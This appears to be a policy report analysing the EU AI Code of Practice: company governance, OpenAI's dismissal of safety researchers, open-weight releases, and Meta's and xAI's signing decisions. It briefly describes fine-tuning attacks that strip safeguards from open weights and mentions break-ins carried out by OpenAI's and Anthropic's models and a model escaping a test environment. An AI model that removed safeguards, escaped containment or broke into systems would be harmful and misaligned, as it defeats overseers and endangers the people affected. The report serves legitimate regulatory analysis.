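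| OpenAI, version 2 | Board's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's leadership decides | Safety Advisory Group | Outside audits of security controls |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, with governance details from 2.0 | AGI Safety Council and other councils | Not in the table | AGI Safety Council reviews implementation | Auditing only as an example of a safeguard |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Unnamed leadership team | Unnamed leadership team decides | Review group, "as needed" | None mentioned |
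| xAI, August 2025 | None named | Risk owners | None named | None mentioned |

xAI has the clearest gap. The problem is not that it lacks a board committee but that its public framework assigns oversight, monitoring and assurance to nobody. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility, and xAI signed the safety chapter. It was still using the same public document in July 2026, though the AI Office's copy may contain more.

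Meta's framework describes a decision process but doesn't identify the leadership team that makes the decision. The Code does not require companies to publish people's names, but a job title or committee name would show who is responsible. Meta has not signed the Code, so this omission does not break a promise.

#### The missing risk executive

The SaferAI study scored twelve companies on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight scored zero.

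A framework with a zero here may still meet the Code. OpenAI assigns the work to its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews threat models and test reports and recommends safeguards. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, describes the group as made up of OpenAI staff. A staff committee is not an executive, so OpenAI would not get the presumption, but its framework does assign the work to a specific group.

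Anthropic's high score doesn't show that it would qualify for the presumption either. When Anthropic updated its policy in October 2024, it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Code's risk executive must not run research. If one person still holds both posts, Anthropic would have to rely on its other arrangements, such as letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the board.

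#### Audit and other outside checks

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores are better evidence of a gap than the scores for risk executives, because Measure 8.1 requires a company to make somebody responsible for internal assurance even if it has no audit department. A framework that mentions no audit and assigns the task to no one else does not meet that requirement.

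An audit can also be too narrow. The audits that the Future of Life Institute credits to Anthropic and OpenAI cover security, while assurance under the Code covers the whole process of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A security auditor might confirm that the weights are well protected without checking whether the company's biological tests were adequate. Anthropic's closest match to the Code's assurance is the outside review of its procedures, which the institute lists under transparency, not audits.

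Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice in the SaferAI study, with a median score of 20% and a peer ceiling of 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of AI risk analysis are still being developed, which makes the low governance scores harder to excuse. But a company can easily appoint a risk officer on paper, and a high score doesn't measure whether that officer ever stops a release.

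#### OpenAI's changing oversight

OpenAI's board committee illustrates why oversight should be separate from ownership. When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the four directors leading it included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to oversee decisions he was also responsible for. By September he had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was joining as its chair. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the committee to reverse management's decisions, which the Code does not explicitly require.

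According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, the committee now belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, not the company that runs the business. The Code may allow this, since it accepts "one or multiple suitable independent bodies" in place of a board committee.

The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gives oversight of systemic risk under the AI Act to OpenAI Ireland Limited, and responsibility for California's law to a US company. If so, the Irish company could do little about the risk it is formally responsible for unless it had prompt access to test results and enough influence to change what people elsewhere in OpenAI do.

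OpenAI has since added outside assurance that goes well beyond security audits. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. This fits the Code's idea of external assurance if the assessors' findings reach the board committee.

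Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions in the table, so their rows cannot establish a gap today.

### Resources

A person responsible for managing risks can do little without staff or access to test results. Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The amounts must be appropriate for the risks, but the Code sets no minimum.

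A simple calculation can sometimes show that resources are too low. Suppose a company has one team for each of the four specified risks, and each team needs 20 business days to test a new model. A year has about 250 business days, so a team can test 12 models one after another. If the company plans 15 releases that each need full testing, it must hire more testers, cancel some releases or cut the tests short. The board should know which option the company has chosen.

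Staff numbers alone are less informative. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai has 20 to 30 technical staff on its safety teams, but whether that is enough depends on how many models they test and what those models can do. Safety teams also need computing power for their tests, and the company may want the same chips for training or for paying customers.

### Risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires a company to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for risk approach it in a "reasoned and balanced" way. Culture is hard to inspect, so the Code gives examples of what a healthy one looks like:

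- leaders explain the Framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns;
- staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company does not retaliate against people for certain disclosures.

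These are indicators of a healthy culture rather than separate duties, so a company that runs no anonymous survey has not automatically broken the Code. A good whistleblower policy also does not prove that the culture is healthy.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's 2025 framework provided anonymous reporting channels and banned agreements that could discourage staff from criticising the company's safety work. OpenAI's framework let staff see summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's findings and report violations under a separate policy. An xAI policy allowed staff to warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks mentioned no such protections, but either company could have them in its general employment policies. The Code's own example of such protections is a policy published on the company's website, not in the Framework.

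### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

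OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on confidential information. In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

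The researchers deny wrongdoing, but they do not all describe the same dispute:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
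- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the fired researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI's framework gives oversight and monitoring to the first two. The researchers warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting METR's work.

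The public evidence does not establish retaliation. The accusation against Wang has no obvious connection to METR or to raising a safety concern, and a company may dismiss someone for reading email without permission. Korbak's account is more troubling because his alleged offence concerned how he did a task OpenAI had given him. To judge it, the committee would need to know which rule he broke, whether he had been told about it, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same.

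Even if every dismissal was justified, OpenAI handled them badly by the standard of Measure 8.3. Staff who work with outside evaluators now know that colleagues lost their jobs, but they can't learn from the public explanation what to avoid. An employer has good reasons not to publish details about individuals, but it could still give the people it dismissed written reasons and explain the relevant rule to everyone else. An anonymous survey of safety staff, one of the Code's indicators, would help show whether the letter's warning is true.

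OpenAI has so far not ended its work with METR, despite the fear that it would. METR was one of the four organisations in the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced about five weeks after the letter.

### Whether an outside evaluator is a "competent authority"

The Code's non-retaliation example protects people from retaliation, including dismissal, for "publishing or providing information" about systemic risks "to competent authorities", if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Telling the AI Office that a model had escaped from a test environment would clearly be protected, but telling METR probably would not.

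METR is a private non-profit with no public powers. The Code calls organisations like it "independent external evaluators" in its rules for model testing, but does not use that term here. In Commitment 9, "national competent authorities" are public bodies that receive incident reports alongside the AI Office.

The phrase is slightly ambiguous, because people do not normally "publish" information to an authority. The example might therefore protect someone who tells the public about a risk as well as someone who tells a regulator. But it would not cover a private conversation with an evaluator. On this reading, a researcher would have more protection for posting a warning online than for discussing the risk with the auditor the company hired, which seems odd.

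There are good reasons not to extend the example to every conversation with an outsider. Commitment 6 requires companies to guard against insiders, and a careless researcher could give an evaluator information that helps someone steal a model. Evaluators also work for several competing developers. A company needs to be able to set and enforce limits on what staff share.

Despite the narrow wording, the researcher still has some protection under the general duty in Measure 8.3. A company that punished staff for answering an evaluator's authorised questions would find it hard to argue that it allows "clear communication and challenge". It would also undermine its own outside testing, since Appendix 3 of the Code requires companies to give evaluators adequate information. The case for protection is much weaker if the researcher went beyond what the company had authorised, and Korbak and OpenAI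 appear to disagree on this point.

Clear rules written before an evaluation begins would prevent much of this uncertainty. They could state which subjects staff may discuss, which details they must remove and whom to ask when unsure. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments cover employee discussions and dispute resolution, so the assessors and the staff who talk to them should have clearer rules than Korbak says he had.

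## How the commitments fit open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights that Commitment 6 would otherwise require them to guard. Anyone can then download the model, run it and retrain it without the developer's knowledge. Several commitments in the safety chapter depend on the developer controlling the model, so they are harder to apply once the weights are public.

### The open-source exemption

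The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from part of Article 53, mainly from documenting the model for the AI Office and for companies that build on it. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Article 55, the basis for the safety chapter, has no open-source exception.

Large open-weight models can fall within the chapter's scope. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained its Large 4 model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the total would be around 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. This estimate is rough, but even at half that speed the model would just pass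 the threshold.

### What changes once the weights are public

#### Withdrawal and recall

Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks become unacceptable. A developer can switch off access to a hosted model but can only ask others to stop distributing an open-weight one.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four sites that offer the weights for download and seven companies that run the model for customers. If Meta asked all eleven to remove it, new users would find it harder to get. People who already had a copy could keep using it without a data centre, because the model runs on two desktop computers. Stricter licence terms, another option under Measure 4.2, might influence companies that fear a lawsuit but would not stop criminals.

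The rule that lets a company deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late is also badly suited to open release. If the AI Office found a serious flaw in the evidence three weeks after launch, the developer could withdraw a hosted model but not weights it had already published. Signatories should therefore deliver the full report before they publish weights, even though the Code does not explicitly require this.

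#### Safeguards that resist retraining

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough for the way the company releases the model, and it names fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards. Most of the safeguards in the AI Office text become weaker when the weights are public:

| Safeguard | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Still helps, but others can retrain the model on the missing material |
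| Training the model to refuse | Others can undo it by retraining |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Works only if the person running the model keeps the filters |
| Limiting access to vetted users | No longer possible |
| Giving others tools to reduce the risk | Helps only people who choose to use them |

A developer's testers must match the skills of likely attackers. Because attackers can retrain an open-weight model, the developer must also test a retrained version.

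OpenAI, a signatory of the Code, published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before release, it retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it better at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, according to the models' system card. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's High threshold in either area. OpenAI has better training tools than most attackers, which makes the result more reassuring, but attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the test.

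#### Monitoring after release

A developer cannot log what people do with copies of a model that they run on their own computers. Some of the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 still work, such as bug bounties and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware. If the developer also sells access to the model, it must monitor its own service. But use of that service will be a misleading sample, because people planning serious misuse have good reason to run a private copy.

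This matters most for manipulation. OpenAI's argument for relying on monitoring to address manipulation does not hold for an open-weight model, because the developer may never see the conversations in which someone uses the model to manipulate people. The developer has to rely much more on its tests before release.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to meet Measure 3.5 of the Code, which requires developers to give independent evaluators free access after release. The Code lists publication as a way to provide that access. But evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so a developer that has published only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests may have to give them the less restricted version separately.

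#### Tracing incidents

Incident reports depend even more on outsiders. If a criminal group retrains an open-weight model and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer has no record of the attack. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. That might happen months later, when police seize the group's server, or it might never happen.

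Under Measure 9.1, the developer must still make it easy for others to report problems. For an open-weight model, they should include the companies that host it and the developers who modify it. A hosting company may have logs that the original developer lacks, so the two could agree before release on when the host will warn the developer.

### When the security duty ends

One of the two rules on open weights in Commitment 6 ends the security duty once the developer has published a model's weights, since they no longer need protection from theft.

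Until a model is published, the duty to protect it from theft applies in full, even if the developer has announced that it will publish the model. A thief might otherwise release a version that the developer had not finished testing or training to refuse dangerous requests. After publication, the developer may still have to protect unpublished versions, such as one with fewer safeguards.

The second rule exempts a model from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The idea is that a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the Code does not explain how to compare two models that are good at different things.

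Mistral's published benchmark scores illustrate the difficulty. Large 4 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, by 41% to 31% on a test of coding in a computer's terminal. DeepSeek's model scored higher, 57% to 51%, on an index of finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws. If DeepSeek's model was already public while Large 4's weights were still secret, someone would have exempted Large 4 based on the security index alone but not based on the coding test.

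The stricter reading is better because the Code says its measures should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A model should therefore be exempt only if stealing it would give an attacker no important ability that public models lack.

Even on this reading, the exemption is somewhat too broad, because Commitment 6 protects against unauthorised access and sabotage as well as theft. Someone who secretly altered a weak model used by millions of people could do a lot of harm, even if a stronger model was available for free. The exemption removes the Code's protection against such tampering, though the AI Act's own cybersecurity duty still applies.

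The exemption also covers only Commitment 6, the security duty. To skip outside testing because a comparable model already exists, a signatory must meet the stricter conditions for a "safe reference model". Published weights help meet one of these conditions, because they let a signatory examine another company's model closely. But if a recent open-weight model has not been through a full risk assessment, or the AI Office has not received its Model Report, a signatory can use it to exempt a weaker model only from the security duty.

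### A worked example: publishing just below a tier

In an invented example, a company's next risk tier for cyber offence begins at a score of 60% on a set of hacking challenges. Its new model scores 46%. The company is deciding whether to host the model or publish the weights, and it calculates a safety margin for each option:

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 46% | 46% |
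| Abilities the testers may have missed | 5 points | 5 points |
| Gains from retraining by attackers | 0 points | 6 points |
| Gains from better tools and prompts | 3 points over six months | 12 points over two years |
| Adjusted score | 54% | 69% |
| Start of the tier | 60% | 60% |

The company can host the model without treating it as having reached the tier, because it can reassess the model in six months and restrict access if necessary. It cannot restrict access once it has published the weights, so the margin must also cover later improvements. On these assumptions, the company could host a model that scored just under 52% without treating it as having reached the tier, but could publish the weights only if the model scored below 37%.

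The Code requires companies to include a margin for capability gains after the assessment. It does not specify how far ahead they must look, though Measure 4.2 refers to risks that will "soon" become unacceptable.

The company could argue that two years is too long, because other developers will publish stronger models before then and its own will then add little to the danger. If it expected this to happen within six months, it could reduce the allowance for better tools to 3 points. The adjusted score would then be exactly 60%, so the model would still reach the tier. The company would also need evidence for its forecast, because if every developer assumed that someone else would soon publish a more dangerous model, all of them could justify publishing.

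Besides hosting the model or shelving it, the company could retrain it without the most dangerous hacking material and test it again, or publish a smaller version. It could also host the model first and publish the weights after learning how people misuse it. Measure 5.1 lists this kind of delay as an example of a safeguard.

### What developers have done

#### Meta

Meta has not signed the Code, but its recent decisions have been similarly cautious. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta has since released both open and proprietary models (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta cited security and performance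 as its reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary.

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* deals with open release more directly than the Code does. It lists open release as one of five ways to deploy a model, and Meta promises to update its published risk report if a closed model becomes open. Meta also usually assesses dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, which suits open models because others can remove their safeguards. The framework covers loss of control, which the earlier version omitted, but it still omits manipulation.

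If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will deploy it only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. This would be very hard to show for an open-weight model, since the safeguards would have to survive retraining. In practice, Meta's rule could therefore restrict such a model about as much as the Code does.

Meta said that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and met the release thresholds in its Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results in the model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Meta therefore released the weights, which it could not recall, before outsiders could see the complete evidence.

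#### Mistral

The European Commission lists Mistral as a signatory of the Code. Mistral released Large 4 in stages, an approach the Code suggests. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release of the weights on 29 October.

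However, Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks. Its score on the terminal coding test rose from 28% to 41%, so results from the first days of the preview may be of little use in judging the version people can now download. If Large 4 is a model with systemic risk, the Code required a full assessment before the preview, assuming the preview put the model on the market. It also required an updated assessment before Mistral released the improved version.

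Mistral reports that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in three public tests, up from about 95% for the preview. This is a good result for someone using the model as supplied, but it does not measure how much of this resistance would remain after retraining, which matters more under Measure 5.1 for an open-weight model. Mistral had no published safety framework in July 2026, so outsiders could not compare such results with a risk tier the company had set in advance.

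### Whether the Code discourages open release

Critics can reasonably argue that the Code discourages open release at the frontier, though it never forbids it. In the worked example, a company may sell access to a model, but if it publishes the weights, it must treat the model as having reached the next tier. Developers that follow the Code may therefore keep their best models closed while others publish equally capable ones. Researchers would also lose the chance to study the best models independently.

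A broader argument for openness is that closed models concentrate power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and warns against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. Mistral similarly argues that open weights let organisations own and control their AI. Measure 4.1 does not mention such benefits, but the Code lists concentration of power among the risks companies must consider. A developer could therefore use part of this argument in its risk assessment.

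The Code only requires developers to judge the risk before taking an irreversible step. It treats publication as a normal way to release a model, and even as a way to give evaluators access. If a model is well below a risk tier, after a realistic allowance for retraining and later gains, the company can publish it. If the model is close to the tier, the larger margin is justified because the company cannot correct a mistake after publication.

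The reply is more convincing, though the Code probably does discourage some releases. Mistral and OpenAI have both published weights since the Code appeared. Meta kept its stronger model closed even though it had not signed, so the Code is not the only source of caution about open release. The AI Office could reduce the remaining uncertainty by stating how far ahead the safety margin must extend and how developers should account for models already public.

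## Meta's refusal, xAI's partial signature and what they meant

Meta is the best-known developer to have rejected the Code, and xAI is the only company the Commission lists as having signed just one chapter. Both companies' published safety frameworks have gaps, but their decisions are weak evidence of how large those gaps are, because neither company objected to a particular safety measure when it explained its decision.

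### What a company gains and loses by signing

The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, but signing changes how they show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A company that hasn't signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they fulfil the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the Office will know less about how it works.

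A company that rejects the Code is therefore still measured against it. Meta's current framework omits harmful manipulation, for example, so in a gap analysis Meta would have to show that it deals with this risk elsewhere or argue that Article 55 doesn't require it to. The second argument would be hard to win. Article 55 doesn't list specific risks, but Recital 110 of the Act gives the facilitation of disinformation as an example of a systemic risk.

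Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount. Meta had revenue of $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). A full year at that rate would put the maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, at about $6.8 billion.

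The risks of signing are fairly small. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the Code changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version. The AI Office accepted that companies would need time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity, and said it would not necessarily treat an early shortfall as a broken commitment.

### The signatories

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. Six of them are among the twelve companies in METR's list of published safety frameworks:

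| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code, on METR's list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Signed the whole Code, not on METR's list | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| On METR's list but not a signatory | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |

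The European Commission updates its list of signatories, so a claim about who has signed needs a date. For example, the list included a company called Accexible in April 2026 but not in September.

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai haven't signed the Code. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, fairly called Meta the "notable exception" among leading Western AI labs.

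The number of signatures is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach, because many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. The Commission claims in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that "most of the relevant providers" have signed, which is more informative. But the drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, so losing one of them matters.

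### Meta's reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced Meta's refusal to sign on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though he did not say which measures.

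By then the Commission had said that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) points out. Meta could therefore have signed the safety chapter, as xAI did two weeks later, if it objected only to the copyright rules, or the other two chapters if it objected only to the safety measures. It either disliked something in all three or did not want to be tied to the Code at all.

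The complaint about uncertainty has some support. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final Code had less detail than earlier drafts on what a company's systemic risk framework should include, which left "a lack of clarity". The Code also leaves important terms open, such as "acceptable" risk.

Meta still faces uncertainty after refusing to sign, because it must comply with Article 55, which is much vaguer than the Code. But it has to defend its safety margins only under the Act, whereas a signatory that misjudges what margin is "appropriate" may also have broken its own commitment.

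Signatories also get help with unclear passages through the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to apply the Code consistently and which the AI Office chairs. At its July 2026 meeting, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Office explained how a company can include information about how people use its model in its monitoring after release. It also said that clauses letting a company follow a competitor in releasing unsafe models could be relied on only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedures. By not signing, Meta has given up a place in discussions like these, although it will probably have to answer questions based on them.

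Kaplan's two objections are also hard to resolve together. The drafters could reduce uncertainty by adding detail, but each new detail would add another measure that the Act doesn't mention.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

A code of practice has to add detail to the law to be useful, so extra detail alone doesn't put a measure outside the Act's scope. The deadlines for reporting incidents, for example, only make the Act's reporting duty more precise. Kaplan's claim holds only if some measures add a new duty or remove a choice the Act leaves to companies. The table compares three possible examples with the Act, the first two from the safety chapter and the third from the copyright chapter, which xAI singled out for criticism.

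| Requirement of the Code | Article behind it | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing for each systemic risk (Appendix 3.5) | Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Outsiders must normally take part |
| Reports of serious cybersecurity breaches (Measure 9.3) | Article 55(1)(c): report serious incidents | Breaches count even if they cause none of the harms in the Act's definition |
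| Public information about web crawlers (copyright chapter, Measure 1.3) | Article 53(1)(c): have a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Rightsholders can learn which crawlers a company uses |

The Code's rule on outside testing supports Meta's objection. Article 55 doesn't say who must test a model, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A company could reasonably read this as leaving the choice to it, but the Code requires outside testing, with listed exceptions. The drafters could reply that Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and that a company's tests of its own product no longer meet that standard. That interpretation is defensible, but the Act doesn't require it.

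Reporting cybersecurity breaches is the clearest addition, because it extends the duty to events outside the Act's definition. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models a year later showed why such reports are useful, but the duty to make them comes from the Code, not the Act.

The copyright measure is a smaller step. The Act requires companies to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from training. A website can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect, but only if its owner knows which crawlers to name. The Act requires only a copyright policy, while the Code adds a publication duty that makes the opt-out easier to use.

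Other measures have a firmer basis, including the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, though these may look intrusive. Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how companies should manage systemic risk.

Kaplan was therefore right that parts of the Code go beyond the Act, but "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, because all three measures concern subjects the Act already regulates. The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate, but that doesn't refute his objection, since a code can cover all of the Act's duties and still add more.

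### xAI's reasons

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter alone, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. Its explanation appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI said that part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

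xAI's position is easier to follow than Meta's, because it signed the part it approved of and named one that it didn't. On safety, it has the same commitments as OpenAI or Google. On transparency and copyright, it must show compliance in other ways, as Meta must for everything.

Copyright may have influenced Meta too, though Kaplan didn't mention it. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025) treats the refusal largely as a copyright issue. It notes that the Code bars companies from collecting training material from piracy websites, and that a lawyer had just shown the US Congress internal messages indicating that Meta staff knew they were using illegally obtained content.

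The same article weakens this explanation. A US court had recently ordered Anthropic to stand trial over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but Anthropic still supported the Code and signed it.

### The letter asking for a two-year pause

Kaplan said Meta shared the concerns of European business leaders who had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. The EU AI Champions Initiative's *Stop the Clock* letter had 46 signatories. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* says they included the heads of forums and associations as well as companies, though press reports often call them chief executives. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) names Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral among the companies.

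The letter asked for a two-year delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems, then due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due in August 2025. It argued that companies needed more time and the rules needed simplifying. It also complained that the code of practice "has yet to be released", as quoted by Out-Law News.

The letter is therefore poor evidence for Kaplan's criticism of the Code. Its signatories published it on 3 July, a week before the final Code came out, so they can't have been objecting to measures in the finished text. They criticised the complexity of EU rules in general and the late arrival of guidance.

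Mistral signed the letter asking for a pause and then signed the Code. A company can think a law is coming into force too soon and still want the simplest way to comply with it.

The Commission rejected the request the next day. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying, "There is no stop the clock." He also ruled out a grace period. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but enforcement began a year later, which came close to a grace period. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, which gave the business leaders part of what they wanted.

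### How others read the decisions

Most of the public argument was about EU regulation in general. When the Code came out, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had helped to design it and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Meta's refusal made that claim harder to defend. The US administration, by contrast, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in August 2025. Meta's refusal also counts against that accusation. Companies do face pressure to sign, since non-signatories can expect closer scrutiny, but Meta declined and kept selling its products in Europe.

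Civil society groups thought industry had too much influence over the Code. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which the 5Rights Foundation also published, said the Code had long drawn criticism for being "heavily influenced by industry". It noted that Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, had complained to the EU Ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office. The letter opposed the proposed pause and did not discuss Meta's decision. Its complaint and Kaplan's could both be partly true, since companies may have weakened some measures while other measures still went further than the Act.

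Meta's competitors signed for different reasons. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported. OpenAI stressed continuity and trust as the new rules took effect. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Google, Mistral and xAI all complained about EU regulation but signed at least part of the Code, so Meta stands out for refusing to sign rather than for its criticism.

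Few of these reactions concerned safety itself, though the later debate over enforcement came closer. In August 2026, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend its resources "solely" on cyber offence and loss of control, and should also check whether companies had considered fundamental rights and risks to society. Her criticism applies to both Meta and the signatories. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the AI Office lacked capacity and wanted it to avoid "niche concerns". If the Office is as short of staff as he suggests, a company outside the Code adds to the problem, because the Office has to assess that company's methods from scratch.

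### Did signing track the size of the gap?

Cohere signed the whole Code despite having the lowest score in the SaferAI study, and Mistral signed without a published framework. Meta refused, although it scored slightly above the median. The study doesn't measure conformity with the Code, but this pattern still counts against a simple link between how closely a company already matched the Code and whether it signed.

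Comparing xAI and Meta on internal responsibility supports the same conclusion. In late 2025, xAI's framework named no oversight body or audit function, while Meta's at least assigned release decisions to a leadership team. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, had the larger gap on this subject, although Meta's framework also had gaps in the risks it covered.

Incentives help explain why a company's decision to sign doesn't match the strength of its framework. A company with a weak framework has a reason to stay out, because signing would turn each gap into a commitment it isn't yet meeting. But it also has a reason to sign, because the AI Office offers signatories patience at the start and simpler supervision afterwards. For a small company with no model above the systemic-risk threshold, signing the safety chapter adds almost no burden.

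xAI signed the safety chapter, so if its confidential Framework, like its public document, omits who oversees risk, xAI has failed to do something it agreed to do. Meta did not sign, so the same omission would be a problem only if its other arrangements also failed to satisfy Article 55.

### Changes since 2025

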